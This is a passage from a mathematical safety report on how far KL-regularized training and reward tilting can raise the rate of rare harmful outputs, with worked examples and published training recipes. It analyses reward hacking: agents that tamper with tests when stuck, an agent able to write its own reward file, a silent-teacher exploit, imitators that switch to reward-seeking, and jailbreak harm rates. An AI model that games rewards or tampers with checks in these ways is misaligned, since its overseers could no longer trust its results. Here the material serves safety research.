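Privacy researchers proved these results before they appeared in work on language models. An algorithm is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. (In this subsection, $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter, not the optimality gap.) In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) wanted to set auction prices privately. This is difficult because a single bidder can greatly change the best price, and a slightly wrong price can reduce revenue to zero. They introduced the *exponential mechanism*, which picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its quality score.

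When two datasets differ in one record, the mechanism's distribution on one is exactly a tilt of its distribution on the other, and the objective is the difference between the two sets of scores. This objective lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the most that any option's score can differ between the datasets, so its range is at most $2\Delta$. The bound on density ratios then gives the privacy guarantee.

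Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A statistical framework for differential privacy*, derive from this a limit on how well someone can infer a person's record from the published result. A test for telling two possible records apart with false-alarm rate $\gamma$ detects a real difference with probability at most $\gamma e^{\varepsilon}$. The false-alarm rate corresponds to the base harm probability $p$, and the detection rate to $q$.

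Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-$k$ Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, noticed that the exponential mechanism satisfies a stronger condition than ordinary differential privacy, now known as *bounded range*. It requires all the log density ratios to fit in an interval of length $\varepsilon$, whereas ordinary differential privacy lets them lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Their definition compares the density ratios of two outputs, and they note that it can equally be stated for two sets of outputs. Applying the version for sets to an event and its complement gives the odds bound.

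Papers also scale the scores differently. Durfee and Rogers multiply them by $\varepsilon/\Delta$ and get an interval of length $2\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon$ when adding a record can only raise scores. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, multiply by $\varepsilon/(2\Delta)$ and get an interval of length $\varepsilon$. In this report's notation, the interval has length $a$.

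The Rényi bound of $\alpha a^2/8$ comes from Cesar and Rogers (2020), *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*. Rogers and Steinke (2021), *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, give a short proof using Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the exponential moments of a bounded random variable. They note that differential privacy alone gives only $\alpha\varepsilon^2/2$, so the bounded-range condition improves the constant by a factor of four.

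Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, found the exact maximum. The largest KL divergence that a tilt can have is

$$\frac{a}{e^a-1} + \log\frac{e^a-1}{a} - 1,$$

and the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ times this value. They prove that the worst case has only two outcomes. At $a = 2$ the maximum is 0.474 nats, and a tilt reaches it when the top-scoring outputs have a base probability of 20.6%. The simpler $a^2/8$ gives 0.5, so little is lost by using it. For large $a$ the difference matters more: at $a = 20$ the exact limit is 16.0 nats, against 50.

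The privacy argument also bounds how much harm can change when developers revise a reward model. Suppose the revision changes every score by at most 0.05 and the temperature stays at 0.5. The new tilt is then a tilt of the old one, with an objective whose range is at most 0.1, so $a$ is at most 0.2. The odds of any harm change by a factor of at most about 1.22, so a harm rate measured before the revision remains a good guide to the rate afterwards.

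### Knowing both the range and the KL

If developers know $a$ from their training settings and have also measured a KL of at most $\delta$, then the odds bound and the worst case for the KL ball are both upper bounds on the harm probability, and the smaller of the two is the exact worst case.

To see why, consider tilts whose objective has one value on all harmful outputs and a single lower value on all safe ones. As the gap between the two values, divided by the temperature, rises from 0 to $a$, the harm probability rises steadily from $p$ to the odds bound, and the KL rises with it. If the KL is still within $\delta$ at $a$, the tilt there is allowed and attains the odds bound. If the KL reaches $\delta$ earlier, the tilt at that point attains the worst case for the KL ball.

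For a base harm probability of $10^{-6}$:

| $a$ | Largest possible KL (nats) | Odds bound | Worst case if KL is at most 0.5 | Worst case if KL is at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.00074% | 0.00074% | 0.00074% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 8.5 | 14.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 16.0 | 99.8% | 5.1% | 17.9% |

The KL bound is tighter in the last row, where $a = 20$. For an objective on $[0,1]$, this corresponds to a temperature of 0.05, and the odds bound allows almost any level of harm. If the measured KL is 2 nats, harm is at most 17.9%. The KL bound becomes tighter than the odds bound above $a = 10.9$ for a KL of 0.5 nats and above $a = 12.3$ for 2 nats.

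The KL bound helps here only if the developer measures the KL. Calculating the largest possible KL from $a$ and using that in the KL bound never gives a tighter bound than the odds bound, because the tilt that attains the odds bound has a KL no larger than this maximum. In the running example, the KL bound calculated this way would be 4.8%.

### A judge that overrates rare outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple model that attains the odds bound, with one good output and $K$ bad ones whose total base probability $p$ is small. The true objective is 0 for the good output and $-1$ for each bad one, but the judge scores every bad output $\gamma$ higher than the good one. Since the judge's scores take only two values and only the harmful outputs get the higher one, $a = \gamma/\beta$ and the tilt produces a bad output with probability $pe^a/(1-p+pe^a)$.

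Testing this judge on ordinary outputs would reveal almost nothing, because its mean squared error under the base is $p(1+\gamma)^2$, which is four in a million when $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\gamma = 1$.

Developers can pay experts to label some outputs and correct the judge before optimizing against it. The paper proposes *envelope sampling* to choose which outputs to label. The method starts from all the objectives that are reasonably close to the current judge. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any of the corresponding tilts would assign, then rescales these values to sum to one. The resulting distribution puts more weight on rare outputs than the model optimized against the current judge does. Developers can sample from it by drawing outputs from that optimized model and accepting the rare ones more often.

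The paper's theorem on the number of labels assumes that each label corrects the judge's score only for the labelled output. Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs with a total base probability of $10^{-6}$, $a = 20$, and the allowed failure probability is 1%. If the labelled outputs are sampled from the base, even 1.6 billion labels leave so many bad outputs uncorrected that the optimized model is harmful about 90% of the time. Envelope sampling needs about 23,000 labels to correct every bad output, provided that the envelope allows for large enough judge errors. With 1,650 labels or fewer, the optimized model is harmful about 90% of the time under every sampling method. In general, base sampling needs on the order of $(K/p)\log K$ labels, while envelope sampling needs on the order of $K \log K$, which is the best possible.

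The theorem covers only strong optimization, since it requires $a$ to be at least $\log((1-p)/p)$, the point at which bad outputs make up half of what the uncorrected tilt produces. For a one-in-a-million harm, this threshold is about 13.8. At $a = 2$, the probability of harm stays below $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ without any labels.

A more general theorem in the paper shows how the density-ratio cap determines the value of ordinary labels. After correction, the tilt's optimality gap under the true objective is at most

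$$\frac{C\,V}{2\beta},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the judge's remaining error over the distribution that supplied the labels. $C$ is the largest density ratio, relative to that distribution, of any tilt whose objective lies on the line between the corrected judge and the truth. If the labels come from the base and both objectives lie on $[0,1]$, then $C$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At a temperature of 0.5 the gap is at most 7.4 times the variance, so a judge that does well on base samples is nearly safe to optimize. At 0.05 the multiplier is about five billion, and the same test provides no assurance.

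The clinical-note experiment, described earlier only for labelled notes drawn from the base, also tested labelled notes drawn from the envelope. The base model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, and the judge was Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians, rating each note's acceptability from 0 to 1 and flagging invented findings. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes from one of the two sources. The researchers then trained the base model against each revised judge using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

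| | Before training | Labels from the base | Labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Acceptability rating | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The results for the trained models were measured after 128 updates. Completeness rose in both cases, so the original judge would have approved either model. The difference in acceptability was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Eight labels were enough because a rewritten rubric applies to every note, whereas the theorem assumes that nothing learned from one output carries over to another. The result depends on a language model's estimate of what physicians would accept. The training was also not an exact tilt, so the odds bound does not strictly apply to the 19.8% figure.

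The trivia experiment avoids both problems. Each of its 58 questions has only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the exact tilt from a Qwen3.8-27B model's probabilities for them. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true score. After 256 labels from the base, the optimized model gave wrong answers more than 33% of the time, down from 37.7% with no labels. After 256 labels from the envelope, it gave wrong answers 2.1% of the time, below the base model's 3.1%.

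Most of the base samples were correct answers, which the judge did not overrate. Collecting labels for all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base. The ratio is about 31, close to $1/p$, as the theorem predicts. Avoiding duplicates explains only part of the envelope's advantage. Even with 58 distinct labels from each source, the error was 36.9% for the base and 19.4% for the envelope.

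Because the trivia model is an exact tilt, we can also use the odds bound to infer how the judge scored answers from the change in the error rate. The rise from 3.1% to 37.7% multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 18.9, so $a$ must have been at least 2.94 on some question. At a temperature of 0.25, the judge must have scored a wrong answer to that question at least 0.73 points above the correct one.

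## Measuring the inputs: base harm rate, objective range, temperature and normalizer

The odds bound depends on the base harm rate $p$ and the range-to-temperature ratio $a$. A third input, the normalizer $Z$, can tighten the bound. The running example sets $p = 10^{-6}$ and $a = 2$ by assumption, but developers have to estimate $p$ from a finite sample, and $a$ is far above 2 in most published training recipes.

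### The base harm rate

If a developer draws $n$ independent outputs from the base and finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the true harm rate $p$ is about $3/n$. This is because the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$, which drops below 5% once $np$ exceeds 3. One harmful output in the sample raises the limit to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. If the harm detector catches only 80% of harmful outputs and detects none in the sample, the limit is $3.75/n$.

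Supporting a base harm rate of $10^{-6}$ takes three million harmless outputs. After ten thousand harmless outputs, the limit on the rate is 3 in 10,000. With that figure as $p$, the odds bound at $a = 2$ is 0.22% and the KL bound at half a nat is 10.2%. More harmless samples lower the odds bound almost in proportion but barely lower the KL bound.

The outputs must be independent, which in practice means one output per prompt. Suppose the base always causes harm on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. A test that samples 1,000 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing every bad prompt. If it misses them all, the developer would report a limit of 3 in a million, when the true average rate is 1 in 1,000.

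Real models cluster in this way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, argue that post-training makes behaviour more consistent, so the chance of a safe answer to a given prompt moves towards 0 or 1. When they trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, they sampled a group of eight responses to each prompt, and in half of the groups every response was unsafe.

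The base rate also depends on who chooses the prompts. Before any further safety training, Qwen3-4B, the base model in the clinical-note experiment, gave harmful responses to 8.3% of the prompts in one set of harmful requests, 38.2% in another and 43.0% in a set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The odds bound at $a = 2$ is still valid for these prompts, but it comes to 40%, 82% and 85%. If just one request in 100,000 came from the jailbreak set, those requests alone would cause 4.3 harmful outputs per million requests, over four times the running example's entire base rate. A rate measured on ordinary traffic holds only while the mix of prompts stays similar, and an attacker will look for the prompts with the highest $p$. Developers therefore need a separate estimate for each kind of risky prompt they can identify.

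### When the base is a learned imitator

A base model can pass every test and still give substantial probability to harm in situations the tests did not cover. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a general weakness of models trained to imitate people. In its setting, the people are trustworthy and the base model predicts what they would do. Training makes the KL divergence from the people to the base small, and the penalty keeps the KL from the new policy to the base small. Keeping both small does not limit the KL from the new policy to the people. If the people never take some action and the base takes it with a tiny probability, even a policy identical to the base has infinite KL to the people.

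The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Each hypothesis has a twin that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then pursues near-maximal reward. The twin's program needs extra code only for the event, the reward and a search procedure. Since the event has never happened, both fit all past data equally well, and the imitator keeps a fixed share of its probability on the twin. A new policy can therefore switch to reward-seeking with only a small, one-time increase in its KL divergence from the imitator. More training data makes this increase larger only as the simplest unprecedented events occur, which happens more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

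If the extra code took 20 bits, the imitator would make the switch with probability about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. A KL budget of 14 nats would let the new policy make the switch with certainty, while an exact tilt with $a = 2$ would raise its probability to at most about 7 in a million. The density-ratio cap still holds when the base is an imitator, but developers can misestimate $p$ if they infer it from how the people behave or from familiar situations.

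Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, as the base. The trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the base wrote the student's, and the reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. A constant KL penalty per token did not work because it became negligible as soon as the agent found a high-reward strategy, so they imposed a hard KL limit on the whole 256-token episode. With a limit of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing, since an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. They used much of their KL in the first few replies, after which staying silent added almost none. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the base's teaching better than theirs 88.7% of the time at this limit and 84.7% of the time at a limit of 10 nats.

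A policy within 10 nats of the base can reliably do only what the base does at least once in about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) conversations. The researchers doubt that human teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, so the imitator probably overestimates its probability. This supports part of the theory, but the experiment does not show that reward-maximizing behaviour in general is simple enough for an imitator to overestimate its probability. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian.

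They propose a pessimistic base as a remedy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The probabilities sum to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, this base never gives an action more probability than the people do, so any cap on density ratios relative to the base also holds relative to the people. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such a base for a language model.

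In a LessWrong thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI system to do what the demonstrators could not. This limitation applies to every bound here, because a cap on density ratios limits rare good outputs as strictly as rare harmful ones. Another commenter likened the silent teacher to adversarial examples in image recognition and suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of the whole text. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that learned reference policies can also make training slow and unstable.

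### Published temperatures and reward ranges

Only the ratio of the reward's range to the temperature matters, so a KL coefficient is hard to interpret without the reward scale. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the coefficient by the scale before using it. For a reward that spans 1, $a = 1/\beta$. The odds bound for a one-in-a-million harm reaches 50% at $a = 13.8$, so for such a reward the bound is of little use to a developer once the temperature is below about 0.072.

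Almost all recent recipes are below that. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper used a KL coefficient of 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) still cites as typical for automatically checkable answers. Coefficients then fell. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 to train a 32-billion-parameter model and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Through the Valley* (2025) used 0.0001 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varied the strength by domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

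KL coefficients in 2026 recipes range from 0.1 to zero. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, used 0.1. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) used 0.03 for agents that search knowledge graphs, *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) used 0.01, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) used 0.001. Reasons for dropping the penalty vary. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because a reference model would not fit in memory alongside the model being trained. In the ablations of *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the model back to the reference in the second stage of training. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) trained a robot-control agent without a KL term, and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) set its weight to zero.

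| KL coefficient | Recipe | $a$ for a reward spanning 1 | Odds bound for $p = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Running example | 2 | 0.00074% |
| 0.1 | *ReviewGuard* | 10 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | *DeepSeekMath* | 25 | over 99.99% |
| 0.03 | *Clearing the FoG* | 33 | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | *Mind the Domain Gap* | 100 | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | *DeepSeek-R1*, before resets | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | *Through the Valley* | 10,000 | over 99.99% |
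| 0 | *Aryabhata 2* | unlimited | 100% |

The values in the third column are probably too low for recipes that use standard GRPO. Chen and colleagues explain that the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers with both passes and failures, this increases the gap between a pass and a failure from 1 to at least 2, and to 4.1 if only one answer passes. A coefficient of 0.1 then corresponds to an $a$ of at least 20, and at 20 the odds bound is 99.8%. The gap also changes as the model improves, so the run does not have a single temperature. In the experiments of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the model learned about as well with a KL coefficient of 1 and this division as with neither, which suggests that the division offsets much of the penalty.

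Averaging over tokens can change the temperature by an even larger factor. The loss in *DeepSeekMath* averages both the reward term and the KL term over the tokens of each reply, so their balance does not change when replies have equal length. If the code averages only the KL term and counts the reward once per reply, the real temperature is the coefficient divided by the reply's length. For example, a coefficient of 0.04 gives a temperature of 0.00004 on a 1,000-token reply.

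The range must include every reward and penalty used in the optimization. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, all instruction-following rewards lie between 0 and 1, but penalties of up to 0.3 for bad tool calls widen the range on other tasks. At a temperature of 0.1, widening the range from 1 to 1.3 would raise the odds bound from 2.2% to 31%. Random noise in a judge's score for a finished output does not widen the range, because the tilt depends only on each output's average score. Learned reward models often have no fixed range, so developers must clip their scores before any of these conversions apply.

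*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why penalty coefficients are so low. With a fixed reference, a policy can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward only if the coefficient is of order $\varepsilon$. The paper recommends a stronger penalty with regular resets of the reference, which makes each round easier to optimize. But the resets also lower the effective temperature relative to the original base.

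Pass/fail rewards need less tilting than that. If the base passes 20% of the time, an exact tilt passes 99% of the time at $a = 6$, or a temperature of 0.17, and the odds bound is 0.04%. Developers who want a guarantee could therefore use far higher temperatures than the published ones without losing much reward, provided training gets close to the exact tilt.

### How the normalizer tightens the cap

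The factor $e^a$ is close to the truth only when nearly all base outputs get the lowest score. The exact cap is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$. For a pass/fail reward with base pass rate $s$, the normalizer is $Z = 1 - s + s\,e^{1/\beta}$, so

$$\max_y w(y) = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-s+s\,e^{1/\beta}} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-1/\beta}} \;<\; \frac{1}{s}.$$

This limit holds at every temperature. As the temperature falls to zero, the tilted policy approaches the base distribution restricted to passing outputs, which multiplies the probability of each passing output by $1/s$. If the base passes 20% of the time, no output can become more than five times as likely, even at the temperature of 0.001 used in *DeepSeek-R1*, where $e^a$ exceeds $10^{434}$.

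| Base pass rate $s$ | Cap at $\beta = 0.5$ | Cap at $\beta = 0.1$ | Cap at $\beta = 0.04$ | Highest harm rate at $\beta = 0.04$ for $p = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 6.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 7.4 | 6,878 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 7.4 | 21,552 | 999,986 | over 99.99% |

The limit of $1/s$ also holds despite most of the uncertainty about the temperature. Dividing the reward by the standard deviation rescales it but still leaves two values on each prompt. Repeating the tilt with a new reference also leaves two values, so the limit still holds as long as $s$ is the pass rate of the original base.

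The harm bound no longer holds if the KL penalty is removed. Every distribution over passing outputs is then optimal, including one that always returns the same harmful output, because nothing in the objective keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions.

For graded rewards, suppose a share $s_t$ of base outputs scores within $t$ of the maximum. Then $Z$ is at least $s_t\,e^{(r_{\max}-t)/\beta}$, so the cap is at most $e^{t/\beta}/s_t$ for any $t$. For example, if 1% of base outputs get the top score and 30% score within 0.1 of it, then at a temperature of 0.1 the cap is at most 100 using $t = 0$ and at most about 9.1 using $t = 0.1$.

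This approach fails on hard prompts. Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a base model by the average of $1/s$ over prompts. If every prompt has the same base harm rate, the average harm is at most that rate times this average. But a few hard prompts can dominate the average. If 99% of prompts have a pass rate $s$ of one half and the rest have a pass rate of one in 100,000, the average of $1/s$ is about 1,000.

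Developers also choose hard prompts, because easy ones teach the model little. For its single-turn reasoning tasks, *K2-Horizon* removed problems that the starting model solved more than 80% of the time and then kept the hardest 7,500. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept synthetic agent tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A single pass in 100 suggests that $s$ is 1%, but the 95% lower limit is 0.05%, which raises the cap from 100 to 1,950. When *K2-Horizon* trained its model for office tasks, 9.3% of prompts initially had no successful answer among 32 samples. For these prompts the data give no positive lower limit on $s$, so $e^a$ is the only cap left.

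On some hard prompts, the harmful outputs may be the only ones that pass. *K2-Horizon* reports that its agent originally ran with enough privileges to write its own reward file before grading. It also reports that some graders rejected every correct answer because the grader and the reference solution shared a mistake. When a task has both faults, cheating is the only way to pass, so $s$ equals the base rate of cheating, and at a low temperature the tilted policy cheats almost every time.

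### Sampling error in $Z$ and the KL

The cap equals $1/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]$, where $g = e^{-(r_{\max}-r)/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1. To estimate it, the developer scores a sample of base outputs, finds a lower confidence limit on the mean of $g$ and takes the reciprocal. At low temperatures with a pass/fail reward, $g$ is practically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Twenty passes in 100 outputs give a lower limit of 13.7% and a cap of 7.3, compared with 5 from the raw pass rate.

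A sample that misses rare high-scoring outputs makes $Z$ look too small and the cap too large, which errs on the safe side. It also makes the KL divergence look too small, which is dangerous. If $s$ is one in 10,000 and the temperature is very low, the tilt's KL is 9.2 nats, but 99% of samples of 100 outputs contain no pass and give an estimated KL of zero.

The tilt's KL is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]/\beta - \log Z$. Phan and colleagues study a way to estimate it without knowing $Z$. Draw $N$ base outputs, give each a weight $\lambda_i$ proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ so that the weights sum to one, and calculate

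$$\widehat{D}_N = \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i \log(N\lambda_i).$$

They prove that the expected value of this estimate exceeds the true KL by less than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any sample size. Their numerical search suggests that the largest excess is about 0.15 nats. The estimate can be much too low because it cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 4.6 nats for 100 outputs. In their experiments with eight possible outputs, the KL at a given temperature was small when the reward favoured outputs that were already common and much larger when it favoured rare ones. A bound based only on the reward's range cannot distinguish these cases.

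For a trained network, developers usually estimate the KL from the log density ratios of its own outputs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the common estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3:

| Estimator | Formula for density ratio $w$ | Average over the new policy's outputs | Average for the worst policy at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\log w$ | Equals the KL | 0.50 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ | Generally differs from the KL | 2.98 |
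| k3 | $1/w + \log w - 1$ | Equals the KL | 0.50 |

The last column uses the policy from the KL bound that is harmful 5.1% of the time. Many libraries use k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less, but it does not solve the problem of rare harms. In the 35% of twenty-output batches that contain no harmful output, k3 averages 0.001 nats. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) warns that k3's exponential term also makes it unstable for long outputs when it is computed on the whole sequence. The safest way to measure the KL for a harm bound is to sum k1 over every token and average the result over many outputs.

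The best estimator for measuring the KL differs from the best one for training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating k1 directly gives the wrong gradient, that k2 gives the right one, and that k3 gives the gradient of the KL with its arguments swapped. With k3 in the loss, as in *DeepSeekMath* and *Clearing the FoG*, a network trained to convergence would therefore not settle at the exponential tilt.

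### Several steps and random environments

When a system earns rewards over several steps, their ranges add up. At a temperature of 0.5, an agent that can earn between 0 and 1 point per step has an $a$ of 2 for a single step and 40 for 20 steps. Bringing the 20-step value down to 2 would take a temperature of 10. In the silent-teacher experiment, the agents also affected how many rewards an episode contained. Those with 20 nats of KL divergence switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more student replies. When an agent can change the number of rewards, the range must allow for the largest possible number.

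*Advantage Matching* (2026) writes the penalized return as a sum over steps of the reward minus $\beta$ times the log ratio of the chosen action's new and old probabilities. Without discounting, this is the same as penalizing the whole output, as with the token-level penalty in RLHF. In ordinary text generation, each token fully determines the next state, so the optimum is the tilt over complete outputs, as in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). All the bounds for exact tilts then apply, with the total reward as the objective.

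In a random environment they do not. An agent can change how likely it is to call a tool but not how likely the tool is to fail. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives the optimum in terms of *soft values*, calculated backwards from the last step. For an action $u$ in situation $x$, followed by situation $x'$,

$$Q(x,u) = r(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big], \qquad V(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{Q(x,u)/\beta}\big],$$

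$$\pi^*(u \mid x) = \pi_0(u \mid x)\,e^{(Q(x,u)-V(x))/\beta}.$$

The average is exponential over the agent's choices and ordinary over chance events. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty, relative to a prior over actions in each state. *Clearing the FoG* correctly leaves tool outputs out of the KL term, since the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

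An example shows how the simple cap fails. An agent has to make a failing software build pass its tests. The base policy gives up 99% of the time and attempts a rewrite 1% of the time. A rewrite passes 90% of the time. In the other 10% of rewrites, the agent gets stuck and can pass only by tampering with the tests, which the base policy does in one of every thousand such cases. The base policy therefore tampers with probability $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 = 10^{-6}$.

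With a reward of 1 for passing and a temperature of 0.5, the optimal policy makes a rewrite 5.8 times as likely and makes tampering 7.3 times as likely once the agent is stuck. Tampering therefore becomes 42 times as likely overall, although $e^a$ is only 7.4. The agent attempts more rewrites because they usually succeed honestly, which gives it more opportunities to tamper when they don't.

The agent exceeds the limit of $1/s$ by much more. The base passes 0.9% of the time, so $1/s$ is 111. As the temperature falls to zero, the agent always attempts the rewrite and always tampers when stuck, so it tampers in 10% of all runs, or 100,000 times as often as the base.

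For a reward that comes only at the end, each choice can multiply a probability by at most $e^a$, so a run with $k$ choices has a cap of $e^{ka}$. There is also an exact formula. The log density ratio of a whole run is

$$\frac{R - V_0 - L}{\beta},$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $V_0$ is the soft value at the start and $L$ is the agent's luck, meaning the sum over chance events of the soft value afterwards minus its expected value beforehand. Without randomness, $L$ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary tilt. If bad luck can never cost more than $\ell$ in total, the cap is $e^{a+\ell/\beta}$, which for long runs may be far better than $e^{ka}$. Randomness after the agent's last choice does not matter, since no later action can respond to it.

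### Tilting token by token

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that tilt each token as the model generates it, without training. They multiply each candidate token's probability by $e^{V/\beta}$ and rescale, where $V$ is the ordinary expected score if the base model finished the reply from that point. A tilt over complete outputs instead uses the soft value, which gives more weight to the best continuations.

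If $V$ is exact, the token-level method still satisfies the exponential cap. The average of $V$ over the base's next token equals its value before that token, so by Jensen's inequality each token's normalizer is at least $e^{V_{\text{before}}/\beta}$. When we multiply the ratios for all the tokens, the intermediate values cancel, so the ratio for the whole reply is at most $e^{(r_{\max}-V_0)/\beta}$. Here $V_0$ is now the base's average score, and the bound is never more than $e^a$.

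But the token-level method does not satisfy the $1/s$ limit. Suppose that a reply that starts by tampering always passes, that the base starts this way once in a million times, and that all other replies pass 99% of the time. At a temperature of 0.001, tilting complete outputs leaves the tampering rate at about 1.01 in a million. Tilting the first token by $V$ raises it to 2.2%, because the 0.01 difference in expected score divided by the temperature is 10, which multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$.

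Errors in $V$ also accumulate. Einbinder and colleagues prove that an error of at most $\eta$ changes a single token's distribution by at most $\tanh(\eta/(2\beta))$ in total variation (the largest change in any event's probability). This bound is about 1% for an error of 0.01 at a temperature of 0.5. But each token can add $2\eta/\beta$ to the exponent of the cap on the whole reply, so over 100 tokens the cap can rise from $e^2$, about 7.4, to $e^6$, about 403. Some methods replace $V$ with an external safety score, whose average need not stay constant from one token to the next. The intermediate values then no longer cancel, and the cap can grow by a factor of $e^a$ with every token.

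## Checking whether a trained policy is close enough to the tilt

A trained network only approximates the exponential tilt, and the odds bound does not cover approximations. Developers can still bound harm if they know the optimality gap, $\varepsilon = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$. To measure it, they can use each output's *adjusted reward*, which is its objective minus $\beta$ times its log density ratio:

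$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the adjusted reward is the policy's penalized score, which is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum of $\beta\log Z$.

### How much harm a small gap allows

A policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ lies in a KL ball of radius $\varepsilon/\beta$ around the tilt. The same two-outcome calculation for KL balls applies, with $\varepsilon/\beta$ as the budget and the tilt's harm probability in place of the base's. If the tilt's true harm probability is unknown, the odds bound can replace it, because a higher starting probability only raises the worst case. In the running example, the odds bound is $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

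| Optimality gap | KL from the tilt (nats) | Highest harm probability | Multiple of the exact tilt's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.8% | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.38% | 520 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.059% | 80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.011% | 15 |
| 0.0000014 | 0.0000029 | 0.0015% | 2 |

If a policy's score falls short of the optimum by 1% of the reward range, about one in 260 of its outputs (0.38%) can be harmful. The untrained base falls short by at most 24% of the range, because it is itself a tilt of $\pi^*$ with objective $-r$, and its KL from $\pi^*$ is therefore at most 0.474 nats. A training run could close 96% of a gap that large and still end at a policy with this rate of harm.

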